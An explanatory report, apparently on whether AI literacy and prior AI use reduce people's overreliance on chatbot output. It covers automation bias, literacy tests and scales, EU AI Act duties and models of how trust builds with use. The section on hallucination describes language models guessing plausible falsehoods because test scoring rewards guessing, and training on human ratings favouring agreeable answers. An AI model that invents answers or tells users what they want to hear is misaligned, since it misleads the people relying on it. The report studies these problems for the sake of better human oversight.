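# Whether AI literacy and prior AI familiarity reduce uncritical acceptance of AI output

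## What uncritical acceptance means and why literacy is expected to reduce it

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn to predict text, which lets them answer questions, draft documents and write code. Some of their output is wrong. Employers, schools and governments commonly respond by teaching people about AI. They expect people who understand how such a system works, or who have used one for a long time, to be less likely to accept its output without checking it.

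The practical question is whether a person who knows that a language model can be wrong accepts fewer of its wrong answers. This takes some care to answer, because a person can accept fewer wrong answers either by learning to spot them or by becoming suspicious of everything the model produces and rejecting many correct ones too.

### Automation bias and the four outcomes

*Automation bias*, a term psychologists used long before chatbots, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had already documented it in aviation, and that many of them understand it as missing or misplaced attention. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong guidance,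 from errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because the system raised no alert. A lawyer who copies an invented court case from a chatbot into a brief makes an error of commission. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it, after a chatbot says it contains nothing unusual, may be making an error of omission.

Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so researchers count decisions. An AI answer is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Microsoft researchers, arrange them like this:

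| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs a person accepts. *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right, measured as the share of right outputs a person rejects. When the AI is right, a person who accepts its answer after checking it is recorded the same way as one who accepts it without checking. Uncritical acceptance therefore becomes visible only when the AI is wrong, so most experiments on the subject deliberately include wrong answers.

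Two further terms describe how well a person's acceptance matches the quality of the output. *Discrimination* is how much more often a person accepts right output than wrong output. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system's answers, or in their own, matches how often those answers are right.

### Three users and a hundred answers

Suppose that an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Three people receive all of them.

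User 1 accepts every answer. User 2 has become wary after hearing a lot about AI mistakes but can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they reject 30 percent at random. That removes 6 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones. User 3 checks the answers well but not perfectly, accepting 6 wrong ones and rejecting 8 right ones.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 14 | 6 |
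| Right answers rejected (of 80) | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 0 points | 60 points |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 20% | 20% | about 8% |

The discrimination row comes from a subtraction:

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

For User 3 this is 90 minus 30, or 60 points. It is zero for both User 1 (100 minus 100) and User 2 (70 minus 70). User 2 accepts fewer wrong answers than User 1 but is no better at judging which answers are wrong. As the last row shows, one in five of the answers User 2 accepts is wrong, the same as for User 1.

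If User 2 had just taken a course on the limits of AI, a researcher who counted only the wrong answers accepted would see the count fall from 20 to 14, and the course would look like a success. A fall in overreliance is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the researcher also counts the right answers that people rejected.

User 2's blanket suspicion avoids 6 errors but loses 24 good answers, so it helps only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of losing a right one. Because the rejections are random, this ratio stays the same however many answers User 2 rejects. If errors are that harmful, User 2 would do better still by rejecting everything and not using the system.

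The final score also depends on what users do after rejecting an AI answer. Suppose that each user works out the rejected questions alone and gets half of them right. User 1 finishes with 80 right answers, User 2 with 71 and User 3 with 83. Passi and colleagues suggest a practical test of whether the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. User 2 fails it, and even User 3, whose judgement is much better, passes by only three answers.

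Calibration is separate from discrimination. A user who expects about 80 of the 100 answers to be right has well-calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but that belief doesn't help find the 20 wrong ones. User 1 might hold this belief and still accept every answer. If User 1's own unaided answers would be right only 60 percent of the time, and checking is impossible, accepting everything is a sensible policy. Passi and colleagues report a distinction by Fok and Weld between *outcome-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether the answer turned out to be right, and *strategy-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that kind of task. The two approaches differ most when the AI is almost never wrong, because following it is then a good strategy, yet accepting a rare error still counts as overreliance when graded by outcome.

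In most experiments, researchers grade by outcome because they know the right answers in advance. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know the right answers. Many outputs are partly right, and many users never receive *ground-truth feedback* (being told the right answer after a decision). Users who never find out that an answer was wrong can learn little from having accepted it.

### How a language model produces fluent errors

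Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns what text typically looks like. When a fact follows no pattern and rarely appears, such as an obscure person's birthday, the model can produce a date in the right form without any basis for the right date. In the second, developers tune the model to do well on tests. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the score.

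In their example, they asked a leading open model for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also derive a lower bound on errors for models that have completed only the first stage of training. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to training on human ratings as another pressure, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

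An error in a model's answer may have no visible sign. An invented date, for example, has the same format as a real one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observe that model responses are often fluent and convincing even when wrong, and Passi and colleagues add that people often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. Learning that language models make things up does not teach someone which particular answers are invented.

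Such general knowledge also dates quickly, and it fits some models better than others. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from which the firm removed questions that had become too easy, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined or answered only in part. The lowest rate was 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the next lowest were 11 and 14 percent. Because the questions are hard, these figures are little guide to error rates in everyday use. They do show that leading models still lack many answers, and that the models with the lowest hallucination rates now usually decline in those cases. A user who learned in 2023 that chatbots always make up an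 answer when they lack one would be too suspicious of such a model.

### What AI literacy covers

AI literacy here means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use them and judge their output. *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) defines it similarly, as a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool. The European Union's AI Act has a looser legal definition, which covers the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (quoted in *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator).

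All of these definitions combine abilities that people can have separately. When a nurse asks a chatbot about a drug interaction, *knowledge* means understanding that the model generates likely text and may fill a gap with a guess. Skill in *use* means knowing how to phrase the question, list the patient's other medicines and ask for sources. *Critical evaluation* means noticing that the dose in this particular answer is ten times too high. A nurse could be strong in the first two and still miss the error, while an experienced pharmacist who had never heard of language models might catch it.

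Only critical evaluation directly produces User 3's record, and much of it depends on knowing the subject. Passi and colleagues expect experts to have the knowledge to check AI output, while novices will probably need more help and more reminders. Kim and colleagues note that some signs of an unreliable answer are hard to notice without knowing the field. So a course can raise AI literacy in the first two senses without making the student better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI familiarity*, meaning prior exposure to AI by hearing about it or using it, is even less directly connected to that skill, since a person can use a chatbot every day without ever learning where it went wrong. Scales and tests of literacy differ in which of these abilities they measure.

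The hope that literacy will reduce overreliance therefore depends on three steps. Knowing that the system can fail should make a person doubt its output, doubt should lead to *verification* (checking the output against a source, a calculation or one's own reasoning), and verification should reveal the error. A person who doubts the output but does not verify it is in the position of User 2.

### The expectation in law and policy

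Policymakers have largely taken the whole chain for granted. The best-known case is Article 4 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of AI systems (roughly, the companies that develop them) and deployers (the organisations that use them). In its original form, as summarised on the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy* page, it required both to "ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who handle AI systems on their behalf. The National Law Review reported that in May 2025 the Commission advised organisations to begin with a general understanding of what AI is, how it works, which AI they use, and what its opportunities and dangers are, most of which is knowledge in the terms used above.

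The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, replaced Article 4 with a weaker duty. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of the same people, but they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms most. The preamble still calls the development of AI literacy "crucial" for giving people the skills to make informed decisions about AI.

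In practice, organisations comply mostly by showing that they made some suitable effort. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, they need no standard course, certificate or advance check by a regulator. The agency recommends that they record the type, content and length of their measures and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether the measures met their objectives. Article 4 does not require organisations to measure whether staff accept fewer wrong outputs after training, though they could choose to.

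Article 14 of the same Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, explicitly mentions automation bias. The Act's high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative history hardly explains why. They did find a European Parliament opinion that called for safety by design and for oversight "based on appropriate training" to overcome the bias.

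Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias and can still affect people who know about it. They also see a mismatch in responsibility, because the provider has to enable awareness while the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation. Enforcement would be hard because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system requires establishing what the right decision would have been, which is impossible for many oversight decisions.

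The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 according to Kahn and colleagues, sets out the reasoning more fully. Under its provision G, states should train the personnel who use military AI, or who approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". That understanding should let them make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration offers no evidence that training produces this understanding, or that the understanding improves judgement and reduces overreliance.

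Provision G calls for an understanding of capabilities as well as limitations, which ought to guard against rejecting good output, but the only error it mentions is automation bias. The opposite error can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues call it *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of algorithmic advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Their example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it. Training that only made the crew more suspicious of the system would not have helped.

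## How AI literacy and familiarity are measured

If a study finds that AI-literate people accept fewer wrong answers, the meaning of that result depends on how literacy was measured. Some researchers ask people to rate their own understanding (*self-rated literacy*), while others give them questions or tasks with right and wrong answers (*tested literacy*). To measure familiarity, researchers usually ask people how often they use AI or record their use directly. Self-rated and tested literacy are only weakly related, so two studies of "AI literacy" may measure quite different things.

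### Questionnaires

Self-rating is the most common method. The review *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, 13 of them self-report questionnaires.

*Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"* (Laupichler, Aster and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of these questionnaires, SNAIL, which is designed for people with no formal education in AI or computer science. Its 31 statements cover technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The technical statements include "I can explain how deep learning relates to machine learning", according to a Mount Sinai library guide.

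*Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* describes how the scale was developed. Experts judged the relevance of draft statements, and then a large group of non-experts rated themselves against these statements. The developers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to identify the three groups and remove redundant statements. Lintner notes that researchers have since revalidated the scale in Turkish and German.

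This work shows that the statements cover the subject and are internally consistent, but not whether people who say they can explain deep learning actually can, because nobody asks them to explain it.

The AI Literacy Scale (AILS) is shorter, with 12 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement, as worded in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, is about being able to evaluate an AI product's capabilities and limitations after using it for a while. That is close to the skill that would prevent overreliance, but someone who has never noticed a chatbot's mistakes could sincerely agree with it. The undergraduates' answers were very consistent across the 12 statements (0.90, where 1 is perfect), but people who overrate themselves on every statement are consistent too.

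### Tests with right answers

In *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) gave a knowledge test, the AILIT, to 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The validated version has 27 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task, and takes about 12 minutes. The same researchers shortened it to 10 questions in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)*. The short form takes under five minutes and ranks people in almost the same order as the full test, but measures each person less precisely.

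Thirteen of the long form's 28 items cover how AI works, including training data and types of machine learning, and only two cover what AI does better or worse than people. After ChatGPT appeared, the researchers reworded 12 items so that changes in technology would not make them obsolete. This helps the test stay current, but it measures general principles more than knowledge of how today's chatbots go wrong.

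The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (*GLAT*), by Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), is closer to this report's subject. It has 20 multiple-choice questions, which the developers selected from 25 after a pilot with 200 students and then validated with 355 more. In one question, an AI tool has summarised a research paper and the student must choose what to do next. The options include accepting the summary because AI tools are generally reliable, and comparing it with the original paper. In the pilot, 72 percent answered this question correctly. Only 27 percent correctly answered that a large language model generates text by predicting the next word, which is about what guessing among four options would produce. Many students therefore knew that they should check a summary but didn't know how the system had produced it.

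Jin and colleagues call GLAT "performance-based", a label researchers in this field use for almost any test with right answers. But choosing "compare it with the original" from a list is very different from opening the paper to check when busy. The question also reminds the student that checking is possible, which a chatbot's answer often does not.

Jin and colleagues tested whether GLAT scores predict performance on a real task. They asked 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds to interpret charts, first alone and then with a chatbot. With chart-reading skill and performance without AI held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher with the chatbot. Chart-reading skill was a stronger predictor, at 0.32. Self-rated ChatGPT literacy did not reliably predict performance with the chatbot, and its estimated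 effect was slightly negative.

This is useful evidence for testing people's AI literacy instead of asking them to rate it, but the sample is small and the result is only narrowly statistically significant (p = .04). It also doesn't show that high scorers accepted fewer wrong answers, since they may have asked better questions or made more use of good answers.

Test questions based on job scenarios may come closer to real use. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) compared a scenario-based multiple-choice test with a more knowledge-based one in a US Navy robotics training programme. The scenario test correlated significantly with performance on two other practical tasks and was the better predictor overall, but the knowledge test better predicted how well people explained their choices in writing.

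### How far self-ratings and test scores agree

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Verí pooled three correlations between tested literacy and self-ratings on versions of the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), a questionnaire. One came from Koch and colleagues (2024) and two from Markus, Carolus and Wienrich. The first of those two is from their 2025 paper, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, which introduced AICOS, a 51-question multiple-choice test for adults. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, separately compared self-rated and tested literacy among Taiwanese teachers, using their own questionnaire and test.

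| Study | People | Self-rating | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues (2024) | 120 | MAILS | Earlier version of AILIT | .21 |
| Markus and colleagues (2025) | 514 | Short MAILS | AICOS | .04 |
| Markus and colleagues (2026) | 2,131 | Short MAILS | Short AICOS | .05 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 288 | Four self-rated areas | Three tested areas | .07 to .24 |

Verí's pooled estimate is .055, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.05 to .16. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. Even the .21 in Koch and colleagues' study is a share of about 4 percent, and .05 is a quarter of one percent. By contrast, AICOS scores correlated at .58 with questions from two earlier tests, though some of that agreement is unsurprising because AICOS's own questions drew on the same tests.

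The pooled figure has weaknesses. All three studies come from one research programme and used German-speaking adults. The largest study accounts for 77 percent of the weight, but its published correlation and p-value are inconsistent with its sample size, and Verí could not resolve the discrepancy.

The teachers' results matter here because they come from a different team, country and questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues also built the self-ratings and the test around the same four areas of literacy, so a difference in subject matter is less likely to explain the mismatch. The highest of their 12 correlations, .24, was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts. The correlation for evaluation, the ability that matters most for catching errors, was only .10.

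Random measurement error doesn't explain the gap either. Adjusting the AICOS result for the imperfect reliability of both measures raises it only from .04 to about .05.

People both overrate and underrate their own AI literacy. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 288 teachers into six groups by their patterns of scores. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did relatively poorly on the test, while another group of 59 gave themselves low ratings but scored near the average. When the researchers separately analysed teachers with and without previous AI literacy education, they found a group that overrated itself only among those with such education. The overrating was mild, and the teachers were not randomly assigned to courses, but the finding is a reason to be careful about judging a course's success by participants' self-ratings.

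### Confidence in the self-rating

A person's rating of a statement such as "I can explain how deep learning relates to machine learning" reflects both what they know and how generously they tend to judge themselves. Hornberger and colleagues used the statement "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI" to measure self-efficacy, meaning confidence in one's own ability, but it would fit just as well in a literacy questionnaire. In their study, American students had the highest self-efficacy, but German students did best on the test.

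Measuring AI literacy by self-report becomes a serious problem when the outcome is also a form of confidence. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had people answer law school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those with higher SNAIL scores were more confident in their answers and less accurate in judging how well they had done. SNAIL measures how well people think they understand AI, not the "higher technical understanding of AI" that Dolan (2025) attributes to the high scorers in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. People who overrate themselves on the questionnaire may simply be the same people who overrate their test results.

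A small calculation shows how large such a link could be. Suppose that general self-confidence correlates at .6 with questionnaire scores and at .5 with overestimating one's results, that knowledge of AI has no effect on overestimation, and that nothing else connects the two. Then:

correlation between self-rated literacy and overestimation = .6 × .5 = .30

That would be larger than any correlation between self-rated and tested literacy in the table above, even though knowledge would have contributed nothing to it. Fernandes and colleagues also gave out the questionnaire after the task, which could add to the problem because people who felt that the session had gone well may have rated their AI skills more highly.

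To separate knowledge from confidence, researchers could ask people to rate their own AI knowledge and take a test of it before the task. If knowledge makes people overestimate themselves, those with higher test scores should overestimate more than others with similar self-ratings. If confidence is responsible, those with higher self-ratings should overestimate more than others with similar test scores. Researchers could also measure confidence on an unrelated subject, for example by asking people to guess their score on a geography quiz, or include a few invented AI terms in the questionnaire and count how many people claim to understand them. The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning people to a lesson that raises test scores and seeing whether overestimation changes too.

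The same reasoning applies when a study finds no effect. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), French pupils' self-ratings did not predict how they managed their use of AI, but this is weak evidence about whether their knowledge would have. Self-ratings are still the right measure for studying confidence. Confidence may well affect whether people check AI output, but that would be an effect of confidence rather than knowledge.

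### Use and the three kinds of familiarity

Surveys usually measure familiarity with one or two questions about how often people use AI. Markus and colleagues asked about use at work and in private, on a scale from "almost never" to "daily". Hornberger and colleagues asked students separately about use in education and in private life, on a scale from "never" to "very often". They also asked whether students had taken an AI course and how often they learned about AI in their free time. These answers rely on memory, and people may interpret words like "often" differently.

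Logs avoid both problems. Fernandes and colleagues used software to record participants' exchanges with ChatGPT. To catch cheating on their test, Markus and colleagues used software that could detect when a participant switched browser tabs. A log of tab switches could also show that someone left a chatbot after reading an answer, but not whether they left to check it.

"Familiarity" can mean having heard of AI, using it often, or having seen it fail. Someone who has read about lawyers citing court cases invented by AI may know a good deal about AI errors without ever using a chatbot. Some measures, such as the AI Background Index, combine familiarity and knowledge in a single score, so it is harder to tell which of the two matters.

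Frequency of use is a poor guide to how many failures a person has seen, because two other quantities matter as much:

errors noticed = number of uses × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs discovered

If an office worker asks AI for 1,000 summaries a year, 5 percent contain an error, and the worker discovers 2 percent of those errors, the worker will notice one error that year. A programmer might use AI a tenth as often, asking for 100 pieces of code. If 20 percent fail and the programmer discovers 90 percent of the failures because the program crashes, the programmer will notice 18.

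Heavy users may even have seen fewer failures than light users, if people who notice a system make a serious mistake then use it less. Using a system also doesn't in itself teach people how to check it. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, cite research in which students often used AI tools but struggled with basic verification and had serious misconceptions about the tools' accuracy.

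Researchers could ask people what AI failures they have encountered and how they found out, but the answers would cover only the errors that people discovered. A user who remembers none may have had a reliable system or may have missed every mistake. An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by showing all participants the same wrong answers and then telling only some participants the correct ones.

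### What each measure can support

Suppose that a study finds that people who score high on one of these measures accept fewer wrong outputs. What the researcher can conclude depends on the measure:

| Measure | What the result would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated literacy | People who feel competent with AI accept fewer errors | Whether they know more about AI |
| Tested literacy | People who know more about AI accept fewer errors | Whether the knowledge itself, or education and general ability, made the difference |
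| Frequency of use | Frequent users accept fewer errors | Whether they learned from failures, or were different to begin with |
| Record of failures seen | People who have discovered errors accept fewer new ones | Whether seeing failures made them careful, or careful people discover more failures |

Education could confound results based on tested AI literacy. AICOS scores correlated at .31 with level of education, and knowing the subject can be enough to catch an error in AI output.

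Tests also measure some ability levels more precisely than others. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below the average of the students who took it, and it distinguishes less well between strong scorers. If a study of AI professionals found no link between GLAT scores and overreliance, the reason might be that the test was too easy for them.

None of the four measures shows whether a person can tell right outputs from wrong ones, so researchers have to measure acceptance separately, using both right and wrong outputs. Verí rated how well 20 instruments or groups of instruments cover reliance on AI, and gave only one a strong rating. It is a questionnaire that students fill in about their own behaviour after solving problems with AI. These ratings are one author's judgement, but they suggest that few of the field's instruments directly measure the decision to accept an answer.

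A self-rating may be more useful when it asks about habits rather than knowledge. Verí describes a 13-item scale by Lau and colleagues that covers verification, motivation and reflection. People with higher scores used more kinds of checks and checked more often. In a fact-checking task that used a GPT model, they also judged more accurately whether claims were true.

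## Why knowledge and use could raise or lower acceptance

Someone who learns that chatbots invent facts may accept fewer of their answers, while someone who learns how well chatbots do in exams may accept more. Daily use could also raise or lower acceptance, depending on whether people see the system fail.

### What each account predicts

Knowledge could lower acceptance by correcting an inflated view of the system. A person who thinks a chatbot looks up every answer in a database will probably trust it less after learning that it generates likely text. Haritz and colleagues cite research in which AI literacy tended to reduce trust in systems whose workings users could not see. They also cite an opposite effect, in which literacy can lead people to see more practical value in AI and therefore rely on it more.

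Alternatively, knowledge could change which outputs a person doubts. A user might learn that a chatbot summarises a supplied document well but often gets obscure citations wrong. They would then accept more summaries and fewer citations, and their overall acceptance rate might not change. Haritz and colleagues argue that calibrated trust requires understanding when a system is likely to succeed and where it fails, and that people who lack this understanding fall back on prior attitudes or superficial cues.

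A little knowledge of AI could raise acceptance if it gave people more confidence than skill, an idea called the beginner's bubble. People who know almost nothing about AI might also accept its output out of awe.

Using AI can also raise or lower acceptance. Users have reason to check less carefully after each answer that seems right, and more carefully on similar tasks after they notice an error. They may also learn about a system's flaws without changing how they use it.

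| Account | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge creates general doubt, but people don't check | Fewer | More | No change |
| Knowledge creates general doubt, and people check | Fewer | Little change | More on all tasks |
| Knowledge tells people where errors fall | Fewer, mainly on error-prone tasks | Little change | More on error-prone tasks |
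| Use builds trust | More | Fewer | Less on all tasks |
| Use reveals errors | Fewer on tasks like those that went wrong | Possibly more on those tasks | More on those tasks |
| Knowledge doesn't change conduct | No change | No change | No change |

General doubt about AI and knowledge of where it makes mistakes would both lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to record whether people checked the AI's answers and to use tasks with different AI error rates.

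### When a check is worth making

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance, which many researchers have treated as a cognitive bias, is largely a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. The paper points out that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

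A simple version of this idea is that a person should check an output when

probability of an error × cost of an uncaught error > cost of checking

If a check takes 2 minutes and an uncaught error takes 30 minutes to fix later, checking is worthwhile when the probability of an error is above 2/30, or about 6.7 percent. Skipping the check adds an average of 3 minutes of later work when that probability is 10 percent, so the user should check, but less than a minute when it is 3 percent, so the user shouldn't. This assumes that checking always finds the error.

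The threshold for checking depends heavily on the stakes. If an uncaught error would waste 10 hours, the user should check whenever the chance of an error is above a third of one percent. Someone with a single, accurate view of a chatbot's reliability could therefore sensibly check a contract but not a recipe.

A study that finds no change in how often people check AI output does not show that an AI literacy lesson taught them nothing. A lesson might raise someone's estimate of the error rate from 1 to 4 percent, but if checking is worthwhile only above 6.7 percent, they still have no reason to check.

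Knowledge can also make checking faster. If a user learns to look up court cases in 30 seconds, the threshold falls to about 1.7 percent. For someone who checks 50 outputs a day, cutting each check from 2 minutes to 30 seconds reduces the daily total from 100 minutes to 25. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most research on verification has concerned high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and that researchers have paid less attention to the cumulative burden of routine checks.

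Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations of the AI's answer made little difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where they saved more of the work of checking. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. In a separate experiment, people also overrelied less when they could earn more for a correct answer.

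These results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and what they gain from it. They are weaker evidence about AI literacy, because the experiments varied effort and reward rather than what people knew about AI. A maze is also unusually easy to check, since anyone willing to trace the path can tell whether the answer is right.

### How apparent success builds trust

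Few people estimate how likely a chatbot is to be wrong before using it. In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely.

In *Trust in automation* (2015), Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments and divided trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and *situational trust* depends on circumstances such as the task and the workload. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about a system and their experience of it. AI literacy and familiarity mainly affect learned trust. Knowledge sets its starting level, and use then revises it.

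A short calculation shows how quickly use could do this. Suppose that a new user has no idea how often a chatbot is wrong and treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After some answers, the user's best estimate is

estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) / (answers seen + 2)

After 50 answers that all seemed right, the estimate is 1/52, or about 1.9 percent. That is well below the threshold of 6.7 percent, so the user stops checking. The estimate falls to the threshold after only 13 such answers. After 50 answers, the user would have a reason to check only if they had noticed at least three errors.

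Suppose a lesson gives another user an initial estimate of a 10 percent error rate, held as firmly as if they had seen 10 errors in 100 answers. If every answer then seems right, their estimate falls to the threshold after 50 answers instead of 13. The lesson leads the user to check some extra answers, but its effect wears off with use.

Users are sometimes right to stop checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains that definitions of *complacency* generally require that a person monitors an automated system less than they should and that failures result. At these costs, a user who stops checking is being efficient if the chatbot really is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but complacent if it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

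People may also fail to check a system's output for reasons unrelated to how accurate they think it is. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier studies and concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. On this account, a nurse who knows a system's error rate exactly might still miss an error while attending to another task.

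*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research suggesting that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of failure.

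Much of this theory comes from studies of people such as pilots, who monitor an automated system for long periods and must notice a rare fault. Chatbot users usually receive a finished answer and can decide what to do with it, so they may find it easier to remember to check it. If the theory also applies to chatbots, users will catch a smaller share of errors as language models improve and make fewer of them.

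### Errors that nobody notices

The calculation above is a seriously flawed way to learn from experience. The user counted answers that *seemed* right, so they recorded any error they missed as a success. They learn only an apparent error rate, based on the errors they noticed.

Suppose that 10 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong and the user notices one error in ten. The error rate then appears to be 1 percent. Fifty answers would contain about five errors, but the user would have a 60 percent chance of noticing none of them. A user who noticed every error would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of finding none in 50 answers.

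More use doesn't solve the problem. After 1,000 answers, the user's estimate of the error rate will probably be close to 1 percent, and they will be more confident in it than they were after 50. The apparent rate would reach 6.7 percent only if they noticed two-thirds of the errors. A user who stops checking also becomes less likely to notice errors, so unwarranted trust can persist.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds this trap into a computer simulation. On each task, simulated users work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn whether the answer is right only by verifying it, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and overly optimistic signal. With a poor AI, final trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was slightly higher when users did not observe its quality through verification (0.534) than when they did (0.497). Because Biswas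 wrote the optimism into the rules, the simulation illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how strong the effect is in real people.

The simulation also includes the influence of other people, which the checking rule leaves out. Biswas made accepting unchecked answers more attractive to users who saw others doing it. As this influence grew, the share of decisions in which users verified the AI's answer fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent. At a moderate level of influence, making checks much easier raised that share only from 4 to 12 percent. An office worker's habits may therefore depend on what they see colleagues do as well as on their own experience.

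Fluent writing can make people miss more errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests a related mechanism, in which a coherent recommendation leads clinicians to put less effort into thinking of alternatives. In both cases, users may count an answer as a success simply because it reads well. Koch expects the problem to be smaller when people know the subject well or get outside feedback, and experiments on repeated use have tested the effect of feedback directly.

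Without feedback, people can go on trusting a machine too little as well as too much. If a doctor overrules a machine's recommendation to perform a biopsy, for example, the doctor may not find out for a long time, if ever, whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan study decisions of this kind in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). According to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from their business school, ESMT Berlin, the setting itself can prevent people from learning whether a machine decides better than they do. A doctor may therefore keep overruling a good machine without any particular dislike of machines.

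### General warnings and knowledge of where errors fall

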